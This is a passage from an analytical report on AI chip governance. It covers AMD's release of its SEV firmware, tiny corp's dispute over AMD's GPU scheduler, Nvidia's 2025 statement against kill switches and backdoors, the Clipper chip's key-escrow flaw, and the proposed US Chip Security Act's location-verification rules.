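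TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) reported that attackers had used code-signing certificates stolen from Nvidia to make malicious programs look like genuine Nvidia software. Computers use such certificates to check whether programs are genuine, while a GPU checks its firmware against separate keys. The theft of a firmware signing key would be far more serious for a governance rule, but publishing the rule's source code would not expose the key, which is not part of it.

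The theft also weakens the argument that secrecy protects a rule from attackers. Criminals and foreign intelligence services can study leaked code, but most independent reviewers will avoid it for legal reasons, so the vendor may face better-informed attackers without gaining reviewers. Secrecy is more useful against competitors. Nvidia still had commercial secrets to protect after the leak, because a rival that copied the stolen code would risk a lawsuit, whereas anyone could lawfully learn from published code.

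### What publication could cost

Publishing the limiter's code could have cost Nvidia money even if every card had continued to enforce signatures. The limiter recognised mining by features of the running program, and a published list of those features would have helped miners disguise their work. Publication is less risky for Petrie's licensing design, because it counts clock cycles whatever the program is doing. A governance rule that tried to tell AI training from other work would be more like the mining limiter, so its code would be harder to open.

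The direct loss would probably have been modest. Even if every CMP sale had depended on the limiter, those sales came to $550 million, a small part of that year's revenue, and many of the miners would have bought gaming cards instead. Nvidia has more to lose if customers use gaming cards in place of data-centre GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have breached Nvidia's terms of service by connecting large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, which may be cheaper than buying data-centre GPUs. They suggest that chip companies could gain from monitoring how customers use their chips, if this let them restrict each product to its intended market.

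Much of Nvidia's income depends on keeping its gaming cards out of data centres, which gives it a reason to build governance firmware and also to keep it closed. If Nvidia used the same code to enforce that division and to report to a regulator, publishing the code could weaken the division. A regulator that wanted to read the code would do better to insist on a separate module with no commercial function. But Nvidia would earn nothing from such a module unless accepting it opened up new markets. O'Gara and colleagues think it might, because governments that could monitor chips reliably would have less need to restrict exports.

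### A limit set at sale and a switch used later

Nvidia can reply that the mining limiter was different from the controls it now opposes. The company announced the limit before the RTX 3060 went on sale and labelled the later cards, so buyers could decide whether a limited card was worth the price. It also said the limit did not apply to cards already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. A kill switch would let someone else disable a card that its owner had bought in full working order, and Nvidia has compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

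The distinction is sound but doesn't cover every governance proposal. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) contrasts export rules that cap an entire chip's performance with controls that let it run at full speed and slow it only when needed. It treats a switch that shuts down the whole chip as the bluntest control that acts while a chip is running. The mining limiter combined features of both approaches, since Nvidia fixed the rule before sale but the card applied it only when it detected mining.

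A vendor could disclose a location-reporting function before sale, as Nvidia did with the mining limiter, and the function could be milder than the limiter because it need not slow the chip. With offline licensing, a regulator could still withhold later licences even if the vendor had disclosed the scheme before sale. Disclosure also means less when buyers have no alternative. A miner who disliked the limit could buy a CMP card, but if a government applied its rule to every exported accelerator, foreign buyers would have no unrestricted version available.

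## AMD's release of its memory-encryption firmware and the dispute over its GPU firmware

AMD makes server processors and GPUs that compete with Nvidia's, and it has faced pressure to open the firmware in both. In 2023 it published source code for a security function in its EPYC server processors. In 2024 it promised source code for the firmware that schedules work on its consumer GPUs, but it seems to have published only a description. Because the same company made both decisions, comparing them gives some idea of which firmware a chipmaker is willing to open.

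### How SEV protects a virtual machine from its host

A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one server. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts that memory, so the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff see only scrambled data. The keys stay in the AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM processor inside the EPYC chip. This processor runs its own firmware, separately from the main cores.

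Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022), in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing*, describe how the parts work together:

1. The secure processor generates a random key for each new virtual machine and loads it into an encryption engine next to the memory controller.
2. The customer starts the virtual machine with a small loader that contains no secrets. The secure processor signs an attestation report covering the code and data that it loaded.
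3. The customer checks the report and then sends secrets, such as the key to an encrypted disk, over a channel that the hypervisor relays but cannot read.
4. While the virtual machine runs, the memory controller encrypts everything it writes and decrypts everything it reads.

The original version of SEV assumed that the hypervisor was honest. A later version, SEV-SNP, adds a table that records who owns each page of memory. The main cores check the table before they write, which stops a hostile hypervisor from altering a customer's data. Customers who don't want to trust the host then have to trust only the memory modules, AMD's hardware and the firmware that AMD has signed. They could not read that firmware until 2023.

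### Google's private review

Google rents out virtual machines that use SEV, so it had its own reasons to check the firmware's security. *Securing the unseen*, a set of slides about the review, says that two Google security teams, Project Zero and Google Cloud Security, started work in 2021. They published their report in May 2022. Forshaw (2022) says that AMD cooperated fully and gave the reviewers the secure processor's source code, along with production chips for testing hardware attacks. The review found 19 issues, and AMD fixed them.

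The findings give some idea of how useful each kind of access was. The team ran a set of cryptographic tests on a real chip, as any buyer could have done, and found that a signature with an unusual format crashed the whole server. It also ran the tests on an ordinary PC, using the source code compiled with a tool that reports memory errors. This exposed a flaw that made the firmware, running in the secure processor's most privileged mode, write 24 bytes past the end of a buffer. An overflow that small can easily go unnoticed on a real chip.

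The reviewers also used AMD's public specification, which contains a diagram of the states a page of memory can be in. From it, they noticed that a hypervisor could change the state of some pages while the firmware was still using them. They then searched the source code for a command with this weakness, found one, and confirmed that an attacker could use it to overwrite a customer's memory.

Another flaw was that one command wrote a customer's secret into a virtual machine without checking that the machine's key was loaded. A hostile hypervisor could unload the key just beforehand, and the firmware would then write the secret in plain text.

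One flaw involved both the firmware and the microcode, which controls how the main cores carry out instructions. The microcode treated a 2-megabyte region of memory as reserved, but the firmware had reserved only 1 megabyte. A hypervisor could exploit the gap to make the processor write into protected memory, and the team used it to overwrite a protected virtual machine's security policy. A reviewer would have needed both numbers to spot the mismatch, and the microcode's number was not in the firmware.

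Google published its findings but not AMD's source code, so customers had to rely on Google's account, even though SEV is meant to protect them from cloud companies such as Google. In *Security through collaboration*, Google engineers Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen acknowledged that closed firmware makes such reviews difficult and said AMD was "working toward a model of open source security firmware". The technical report called for designers of secure systems to share more about their work, describing this as "the only way to truly audit and build trust in a system".

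### What AMD published in 2023

AMD released the SEV source code the following year. In an announcement posted on the hardware site TechPowerUp, AMD said the release would increase transparency and let customers thoroughly review the technology behind the virtual machines they rent from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. IT-Online reported that Mark Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, welcomed AMD's decision to publish "portions of their security firmware".

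The release covers fourth-generation EPYC processors, whereas Google had reviewed the third generation. As of May 2024, AMD described the code in its public repository as the source for one firmware version, 1.55.25.

AMD's licence, which AboutCode's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) Firmware License* reproduces, is much more restrictive than an ordinary open-source licence. People may copy and modify the code to evaluate it, and may distribute it, but only for use with AMD hardware. They may not combine it with other code in a way that would put any of it under different terms. AMD also doesn't accept contributions.

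Several of these terms address the usual reasons for secrecy. Competitors are not allowed to use the code in their own chips, and AMD avoids the work of running a public project. The licence also forbids people to use the code to develop inventions they want to patent or to analyse patents they already hold. This reduces the risk that a patent holder will read the source to look for infringements, although AMD might struggle to prove that someone had done so.

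Outsiders probably can't reproduce the binary that AMD ships. A commenter on the forum thread for Phoronix's *AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source* wrote that the release lacks header files and build scripts. This is only one user's claim, but it is consistent with AMD's announcement and licence, in which AMD promises only that people can assess the code, and that doesn't require a complete build. Researchers could still test parts of the code on a PC, as Google's team did, if they wrote replacements for whatever is missing.

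A modified version of the firmware will not run on a customer's server, because the secure processor's bootloader checks signatures before it runs other programs, as the start-up code on Nvidia's GPUs does. Another commenter in the Phoronix thread complained that this keeps owners from using their own builds.

Customers can check which firmware version is running, because the attestation report includes version numbers. For one vulnerability, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* told customers to look for at least version 4 of the bootloader, 24 of the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 of the microcode. The check is useful because on fourth-generation systems AMD delivers SEV firmware through server BIOS updates that the cloud company has to install. AMD also prevents anyone from passing off old firmware as new by making the chip's attestation key depend on the firmware version. An older version can't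 access the keys of newer ones. But customers can't tell from a version number whether AMD built the binary from the source it published.

AMD also had an open-source project, openSIL, for initialising the processor when a computer starts. LinuxSecurity's *Open-Source AMD SEV Firmware Enhances Security For EPYC Virtual Machines* said in 2023 that openSIL would eventually replace AGESA, AMD's existing start-up code. This is more ambitious than the SEV release because AMD would replace code its products use, not just let people inspect it.

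### tiny corp's request for the GPU scheduler

The dispute over AMD's GPU firmware began with crashes at tiny corp, a start-up founded by the programmer George Hotz. It was developing the tinybox, an AI computer with six of AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX gaming cards. In March 2024 tiny corp complained publicly that training runs were failing with errors from the Micro Engine Scheduler (MES), which schedules the GPU's graphics and computing work. Only AMD could fix the scheduler's firmware, so tiny corp asked AMD to open it. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that the "team is on it", according to Phoronix's *Lisa Su Says The "Team Is On It"*.

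After a call between the two companies, tiny corp said it would commit to the AMD cards only if AMD published a plan for opening the firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Tiny Corp is 70% confident that AMD will make at least some* (2024) reports that tiny corp wanted the code for scheduling and managing the GPU's memory hierarchy. It didn't mind if AMD kept the code for HDCP, a copy-protection system for video, closed.

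Later that month tiny corp put the AMD tinybox on hold. It now thought another component, the command processor, was causing crashes too, and it had no way to record the state of a failed GPU. In a statement quoted in Phoronix's *Tiny Corp Puts Their AMD-Powered Compute Boxes "On Hold"*, it called the firmware "complex, undocumented, closed source, and signed". It said it would return to AMD once it could build the driver and firmware through an open, reproducible process and run them on its own cards. AMD had not offered this to cloud customers who use SEV either.

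On 4 April, AMD said it would publish documentation for the scheduler towards the end of May, followed by source code "for external review and feedback". Larabel (2024) warned in *AMD Working To Release MES Documentation & Source Code* that AMD's legal and code reviews can take a long time and sometimes end without publication. Later in April, AMD also promised to open other parts of its Radeon software during the year. Tom's Hardware's *AMD pushes forward with its Radeon stack open-sourcing plans* reported that tiny corp dismissed the scheduler news as "a red herring" and asked for documentation of the hardware scheduler, which it suspected of causing deadlocks.

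AMD released the documentation slightly early. It was a 54-page PDF that anyone could read without signing a confidentiality agreement, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*. AMD described it as an introduction to the scheduling architecture, not a programming guide. The source code still appeared to be in legal review.

Two years later, in May 2026, AMD still listed the PDF on its page of GPU documentation, with no source code beside it. The page is mostly manuals, so AMD may have released the code elsewhere, but its absence is a poor sign for a release that was supposed to follow within weeks or months.

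Outsiders have had to guess at AMD's reasons. TechPowerUp's *AMD Documents the Firmware of its GPU Scheduler* says that AMD did not agree to open the firmware, probably because it is too close to the company's core GPU designs. That account is hard to reconcile with AMD's promise in April. The legal review may have found another company's code, or AMD may have decided that the source would reveal too much, but outsiders could not tell which.

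tiny corp found a way around the scheduler. It wrote its own driver, which tinygrad's *AM Driver* documents, to attach work directly to the GPU's compute engine. The driver uses a single compute queue, so it has little need for a scheduler that shares the GPU among many. It does still load AMD's firmware for other parts of the card.

AMD lost some goodwill and probably a small number of sales because of the delay. Harper reports in *AMD announces open-sourcing of its GPU software stack and documentation, including MES* that tiny corp began offering a version of the tinybox with Nvidia cards, although it advertised the AMD version as $10,000 cheaper for the same computing power. Relations later improved. In March 2025 Hotz, writing as geohot in *AMD YOLO*, announced that AMD was sending his company two machines with the MI300X, its data-centre accelerator. He said tiny corp had by then rewritten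 almost all the software between AMD's hardware and PyTorch, a popular AI programming library.

### Why AMD opened one and not the other

AMD's cloud customers had a good reason to want the SEV source. SEV is useful mainly to people who doubt the company running the server, and a review by Google can't easily settle those doubts. AMD gave customer review as a reason for the release, and Google had mentioned the plan a year earlier. AMD has also supported other open security designs, including Caliptra, a root of trust that it develops with other chip and cloud companies.

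But the need for trust doesn't explain why AMD didn't release more code. SEV also depends on the secure processor's bootloader, where Google found some of the flaws, and on the microcode. Customers have as much reason to inspect these as the SEV program. The forum commenter who mentioned the missing build scripts described the release as the code for just one of the secure processor's applications, which fits Russinovich's word "portions".

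Commercial sensitivity could explain that limit. A competitor would learn fairly little from the SEV-SNP firmware, because it relies on standard cryptographic algorithms and carries out commands that AMD had already documented. The bootloader works with programs that initialise the silicon, and their code might reveal more about the hardware. The scheduler's source would show how AMD distributes work across a GPU. tiny corp argued that opening the scheduler and memory management was "what it takes to push the performance of neural networks", which may have given AMD another reason to keep that code from competitors.

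The scheduler may be less valuable than this suggests. AMD already publishes its GPUs' instruction sets and much of their software, and it has described the scheduler's architecture in some detail. tiny corp's driver also runs AI programs without the scheduler. On a machine that runs one large job at a time, most of the performance probably doesn't come from the scheduler.

The two groups also wanted different things from AMD. Cloud customers wanted to check code, which AMD could allow while keeping its signing key and control of every release. The start-up tiny corp wanted to change code and run it. AMD would have had to sign tiny corp's builds or sell cards that accepted firmware from anyone, and might then have had to deal with cards damaged by that firmware. It would have given up more control for a much smaller customer. AMD's choices are consistent with this explanation and with those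 based on trust and commercial secrecy, but two cases are too few to separate the three.

A small, separate governance module would resemble the SEV firmware more than the scheduler, since other parties would need to read it but not change it. AMD has shown that a chipmaker can publish such code under a restrictive licence without giving up its signing key. But a regulator would need more than AMD provided, including a reproducible build and the source for the boot code and each new version.

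SEV-SNP's security model also excludes physical attacks on the processor, and a governance module would have to withstand those attacks. Customers wanted SEV because it protected them, but few buyers would ask for a module that restricts what they can do with their own hardware.

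## Nvidia's 2025 statement against kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia made its most detailed public case against building kill switches and backdoors into chips on 5 August 2025, in a short blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way into a system that bypasses its owner's control. This statement combines a factual claim about Nvidia's existing chips with an opinion about what governments should require, and the two need different evidence.

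### The summons over the H20

In May 2025, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. They wanted to stop smugglers from taking export-controlled chips to China. At about the same time, one lawmaker proposed restricting whether a chip could start, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. In July, the White House said in its AI Action Plan that the government should explore location verification.

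Nvidia was meanwhile trying to get back into the Chinese market with the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked H20 sales to China in April and allowed them again in July. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on the messaging app WeChat that foreign manufacturers might have put backdoors in some chips and could use them to control devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips instead.

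Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20 and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement. The CAC said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as already "mature". It did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

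This was weak evidence of a backdoor, because if lawmakers want to make a company add a function, its chips probably don't have it yet. The CAC's claim that location tracking was feasible had better support, since researchers had already demonstrated a version of it on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But estimating a chip's distance does not require the ability to switch it off.

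Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons. A spokesperson said the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Reber published his post five days later.

### A company with two governments to reassure

China had provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the company's previous financial year, according to Tech Edition (2025). Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. To sell them, Nvidia needed permission from the US government, and it needed the Chinese government not to deter buyers.

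The CAC could impose only trivial fines. Geopolitechs puts the maximum for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company that May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying from it.

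Senior Democratic senators had written of their "grave concerns" about the H20 sales, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China wanted the ban restored. Nvidia therefore had to be careful about what it told either government. The CAC could quote as proof any assurance to Congress that Nvidia could track its chips reliably, and Congress would have another reason to pass the bill if Nvidia told the CAC that nobody could track them.

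Reber avoided the problem by attacking kill switches and backdoors, which were easier to condemn, and not mentioning the Chip Security Act or location verification. Nvidia issued the post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. In the English text, he warns of harm to "America's economic and national security interests", while the Chinese title states that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or monitoring software. Reber had spent more than ten years in technology and security roles for the US government, according to his Nvidia biography, which may have given him credibility in Washington but probably didn't help in Beijing.

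### Single points of failure

Reber first argues that a built-in control gives attackers one target whose capture would affect every chip. He lists uses of Nvidia GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. If all these chips obeyed the same shutdown command, anyone who stole the means of sending it could do enormous damage. He contrasts this with "defense in depth", in which several layers of protection prevent any single flaw from bringing down a system.

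This is a good argument against a remote off switch. It applies much less to location reporting, which doesn't disable anything. An attacker who broke a location check might learn roughly where some chips were, or make a smuggled chip appear to be somewhere else, but could not use the check itself to turn off a radar system. Transformer similarly argues that location checks based on signal delay need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the bill requires neither. The bill also targets export-controlled chips, so it would not cover many of the devices on Reber's list.

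Nvidia's GPUs already depend on a single-point control, because Nvidia holds the key that signs their firmware. Someone who stole that key could sign malicious firmware that the chips would accept, but would still need a way to install it. Few people would give up signature checks because of this risk, since the checks prevent many more attacks than they make possible. A governance rule needs a similar comparison of benefits and risks, so it isn't enough to say, as Reber does, that single-point controls are "always a bad idea".

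Offline licensing fails differently from a remote switch. Someone who stole the regulator's licensing key could issue unauthorised licences, which would defeat the rule but would not stop anybody's chips. The danger to owners is that a technical fault or a mistake by the regulator could delay a hospital's next licence, without any attack.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, argues that even location reporting is dangerous. American and allied governments would buy the same chips as everyone else, so a flaw could reveal the location of chips in military or other sensitive systems. The group also warns that attackers might use the reporting mechanism as a way in to disable a chip. Whether they could depends on how well the chip isolates the location code from the rest of its firmware.

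The Center also worries that the requirements would grow. The Senate bill would have the Commerce and Defense departments study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, which could include slowing or disabling them. The Center points out that think tanks have already proposed offline licensing and limits on which other chips a chip can connect to. Open code would let owners see when an update added a shutdown function, but it would not stop a government from requiring the update.

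The Center also doubts that location checks would work well enough to justify the risk. Owners can easily fake a location reported by the chip itself, and delay-based methods are imprecise. Even an accurate location may not reveal who is using the chip. A GPU in Singapore might belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or a Chinese shell company might be using it to train a model.

### Secret controls and permanent ones

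"There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," Reber writes. He compares backdoors to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let programs read data they should not have had access to. When researchers discovered them, governments and companies worked together to remove the risk, and Reber thinks it would be perverse for governments to demand new weaknesses.

But a governance rule doesn't need to be secret. A government could write the rule into law, the chipmaker could describe it to buyers before sale, and anyone could read the source code. Reber himself says that good security requires "independent validation", and publishing the code would let many more people do this.

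Disclosure doesn't make every control safe. If a government can shut down a foreign rival's chips, reading the shutdown code will not make the rival feel much safer. The rival would learn who can send the command, what it does and whether the chip can reject it, but would still have to check that the chip contains no second, hidden control.

Reber calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". That applies to circuits and read-only memory, but vendors can patch firmware. Reber's own examples support this point, because vendors dealt with Spectre and Meltdown largely through software and microcode updates, and most owners kept their processors. Transformer cites research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimating that a firmware update for location checks might cost less than $1 million to roll out. In one of the institute's estimates,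 the work takes as little as six months. Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the processors.

Patching works only while the vendor supports the chip and the owner installs the updates. The Center warns that older chips could keep their flaws after the rules and technology had changed, adding work for security teams that already struggle with outdated products. A smuggler would have little reason to install an update that fixed a location check. The vendor could make the chip stop working without the update, but that would amount to a kill switch.

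Patching also doesn't address the second half of Reber's complaint, that the mechanism is outside the user's control. Nvidia and the supporters of governance firmware disagree about who should control a chip after its sale, which better engineering won't resolve.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed to encrypt telephone calls while still letting the police listen with legal permission. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recounts its history in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary phones. The government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed Clipper as an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to use the chip by agreeing to buy a large number of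 the devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) introduced the chip to the public that April. Companies then needed a government licence to export strong encryption, and Clipper offered them an easier route to foreign markets. The system used key escrow, which means that someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. It worked as follows:

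1. Each chip left the factory with a serial number and its own secret key. Two separate agencies each held one part of that key, so neither could use it alone.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. Each chip sent a 128-bit packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit temporary key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting an invalid packet. The chip encrypted the whole packet with another key that all the chips shared.
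4. The receiving chip checked the packet and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.
5. To listen in, the police recorded the call and the packet, then used the shared key to read the serial number. With legal authorisation, they could get both parts of that chip's key from the agencies, recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

In 1994, Blaze found that users could defeat the system with a fake packet. The receiving chip did not have the sender's secret key, so it could not check whether the packet contained the temporary key. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which about one random packet in 65,536 would pass. Blaze could test random packets on his own chip until one passed. A user who sent that packet would get Clipper's strong encryption, but the police could not recover the key from it.

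The flaw let users escape the control but did not let strangers listen to their calls. The Center writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with Blaze's account. Reber writes more vaguely that flaws could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, which could cover what Blaze found but suggests a danger to ordinary users. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied to Blaze that the system had met its basic objective and that its use was voluntary. Frankel and Yung later carried out further attacks on Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

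Blaze doubts that Clipper would have succeeded even with a better checksum. Its growing database of keys would have been an attractive target for eavesdroppers. The system also required special hardware, when software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. Only AT&T produced a full product with the chip, and by the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules and abandoned key escrow.

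Reber is right that Clipper failed and that its store of keys was a central weakness. The strength of this objection to a governance rule depends on which secrets the rule needs. Location checks don't need a database of secret keys, because each chip can keep its private key and give verifiers only the public one. They also don't reveal what the owner is computing, whereas a stolen Clipper key could expose private conversations.

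The White House announced Clipper and explained its purpose, so it is a poor example of a secret backdoor. But the government classified the encryption algorithm and the details of the access packet. It offered outside experts a confidential look at the algorithm, but Blaze found a flaw in how the chip checked the packet. A chipmaker could make the same mistake by publishing the cryptography in a governance module while keeping the code that enforces the rule closed. Clipper is better evidence for publishing the whole mechanism than for rejecting every built-in control.

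People who disliked Clipper could encrypt their messages with software instead, but buyers of the most advanced accelerators have fewer alternatives. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still far better than anything China could make itself. Chips with a control might therefore keep selling even if buyers disliked it, at least until competitors caught up.

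### Foreign trust and optional software

Reber warns that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The H20 summons supports his warning, because Chinese officials cited the Chip Security Act as a reason to question Nvidia's chips even though Congress had not passed it. Transformer says tracking requirements could push foreign buyers towards suppliers such as Huawei, though it judges Huawei far behind in quality and scale. The Center adds that extra components and processing could make American chips slower and less efficient, which would give buyers another reason to leave.

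Open code could reduce buyers' fear of a hidden shutdown function if they can study a location check and confirm that the chip runs it. But some buyers will object to what the code openly does. A Chinese company, for example, might understand the code perfectly and still refuse to report its location to an American regulator.

Reber accepts monitoring software that is optional and under the user's control. He rejects the comparison between GPU kill switches and phone features such as remote wipe, because phone owners choose whether to use those features. He also says Nvidia has "always supported open, transparent software" for tasks such as diagnostics and performance monitoring. That description is generous, because Nvidia opened its Linux kernel modules only in 2022.

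The distinction between a tool that serves the owner and one that can act against the owner is sensible. But optional software is weak as export policy, because a smuggler will turn it off. Reporting software could still help if buyers had to keep it running as a condition of sale. They would be able to remove it, but a chip that stopped reporting would give the seller or regulator a reason to investigate.

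Some existing products fall between Reber's two categories. A reader comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the security company Absolute, which says its technology is in the firmware of more than 600 million devices. The company says the software, once activated, stays on a device even if someone replaces the hard drive or updates the firmware. This is marketing material, so the claim about resilience may be exaggerated, but it shows how a customer could choose a control and later be unable to remove it easily. A chipmaker could ask buyers to consent to a location check in the same way, though consent would mean little if every comparable chip came with the same condition.

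### A denial about closed firmware

Reber contrasts optional software with a hardwired kill switch, which leaves out much of what researchers have proposed. He does not discuss governance firmware that is mandatory for the owner but that anyone can inspect. His post therefore shows that Nvidia opposes remote shutdown, but not how the company would respond to a small, open module that only reported a chip's location.

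His claim that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoors may well be true, and the CAC published no technical evidence against it when it summoned the company. But outsiders can't fully check the claim, because most of the firmware is closed and attestation would not reveal a backdoor that Nvidia itself put there.

A Chinese data-centre operator could run some tests without the source code. It could record its servers' network traffic to look for unexplained messages, or cut the servers off from the internet and see whether the GPUs kept working. These tests might expose a crude remote-control function, but they would probably miss one triggered only by a certain date or a rare sequence of instructions.

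Outside researchers also look for flaws in Nvidia's products, including some at Huawei, one of its main Chinese competitors. Nvidia publicly credits two researchers at a Huawei Cloud security laboratory for reporting a flaw. But finding and fixing individual flaws can't prove that closed firmware has no hidden function. The CAC had asked about both backdoors and accidental vulnerabilities, and no chipmaker can honestly promise that its code has no accidental vulnerabilities.

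Nvidia could have offered a private source-code review, as AMD did for Google. But a review by a Chinese regulator would have been much harder to arrange, because Nvidia would have had to consider its trade secrets and the reaction in Washington. A chipmaker that had already published its security firmware could have pointed both governments to the code without giving either special access.

### China's response

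The day after Nvidia's first denial, a commentary titled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" called on the company to provide "convincing proof of security" (Jiang, 2025). Many news outlets treated it as an official editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but the China Media Project found that it had not appeared in the printed paper. A young commentator had written it in a chatty style for the newspaper's WeChat account, where it carried less authority. The China Media Project interpreted it as an attempt to pressure Nvidia, not a formal statement of the leadership's view.

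The accusations continued after Reber's post. On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, claimed that Nvidia's chips could carry out a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media*. The account also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, Reuters reported.

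Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had also sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks discouraging them from using the H20, especially for work related to government or national security. The article's sources were anonymous, and some of the notices may have gone out before Reber's post.

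Better evidence from Nvidia might not have changed this policy. The Ministry of State Security had recommended Chinese chips before the summons, and Chinese technology companies were forming alliances to compete with Nvidia after the H20's return, according to Caixin Global (2025). Even if Beijing believed Nvidia's denial, it had a reason to discourage purchases, which was to help China's own chip industry. Open firmware would have answered some of the security questions and made them harder to use as a pretext, but Beijing would still have had that industrial motive.

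Nvidia also still depended on Washington. According to DW's *黄仁勋闪访台积电 称新款芯片出口中国将由华盛顿定夺*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 22 August that the company was discussing a successor to the H20 for China with the US government, and that the government would decide.

At the end of August 2026, Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* still had the same wording as in January, including the promise that kill switches "never will be" part of a trustworthy system. The tracking software Nvidia later developed for its customers fits the exception Reber made for optional tools.

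## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Location reporting is closer to being put into practice than metering or licensing. In May 2025, Nvidia's public position was that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). A year and a half later, Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to use its software to show US officials where their GPUs were. Meanwhile, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks or inventories for exported AI chips, got most of the way through Congress despite the chip industry's opposition.

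### What the bill would require

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed computer chips as a physicist, said he wanted rules to confirm that exported chips stayed where their licences allowed and to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. Ten days later, eight House members from both parties introduced a bill on location verification, Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and left more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

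The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican who sponsors the bill with Foster, offered another version as an amendment to a larger bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives most of the work to the Commerce Department:

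1. On the day the bill becomes law, Commerce starts to assess which methods could reveal that someone has diverted a chip, and what each would cost.
2. Within 210 days, it tells Congress which methods it plans to propose.
3. It publishes draft rules within 270 days and final rules within a year. Every covered chip that a company exports, or moves within or between foreign countries, must then have a "chip security mechanism".
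4. Within two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce considers stronger mechanisms. It has up to two years after each assessment to require them, so the last could arrive seven years after the law.

The rules would cover chips designed or marketed for data centres. They would leave out CPUs, most gaming cards and every chip inside the United States.

The amendment names three methods and lets Commerce accept others that work as well. It can require different methods for different regions and companies.

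| Method | How it works | What the chip needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Auditors visit the approved site and count the chips | Nothing new | The owner can prepare if visits are predictable |
| Company attestation | A US-based company, or another that Commerce trusts, certifies that it can account for all the chips under its control | Nothing new | Commerce depends on the company's records and honesty |
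| Network ping | A trusted server times the chip's replies | A secret key, and software or firmware that answers the server | The chip needs a network connection, and a slow reply proves little |

Commerce could therefore enforce the law without any governance firmware. But inspections need staff. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* said that by July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for Commerce, was struggling to carry out its existing checks with a small budget and outdated technology. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would let BIS set aside the chips that had almost certainly not moved and send its few inspectors to look for the rest.

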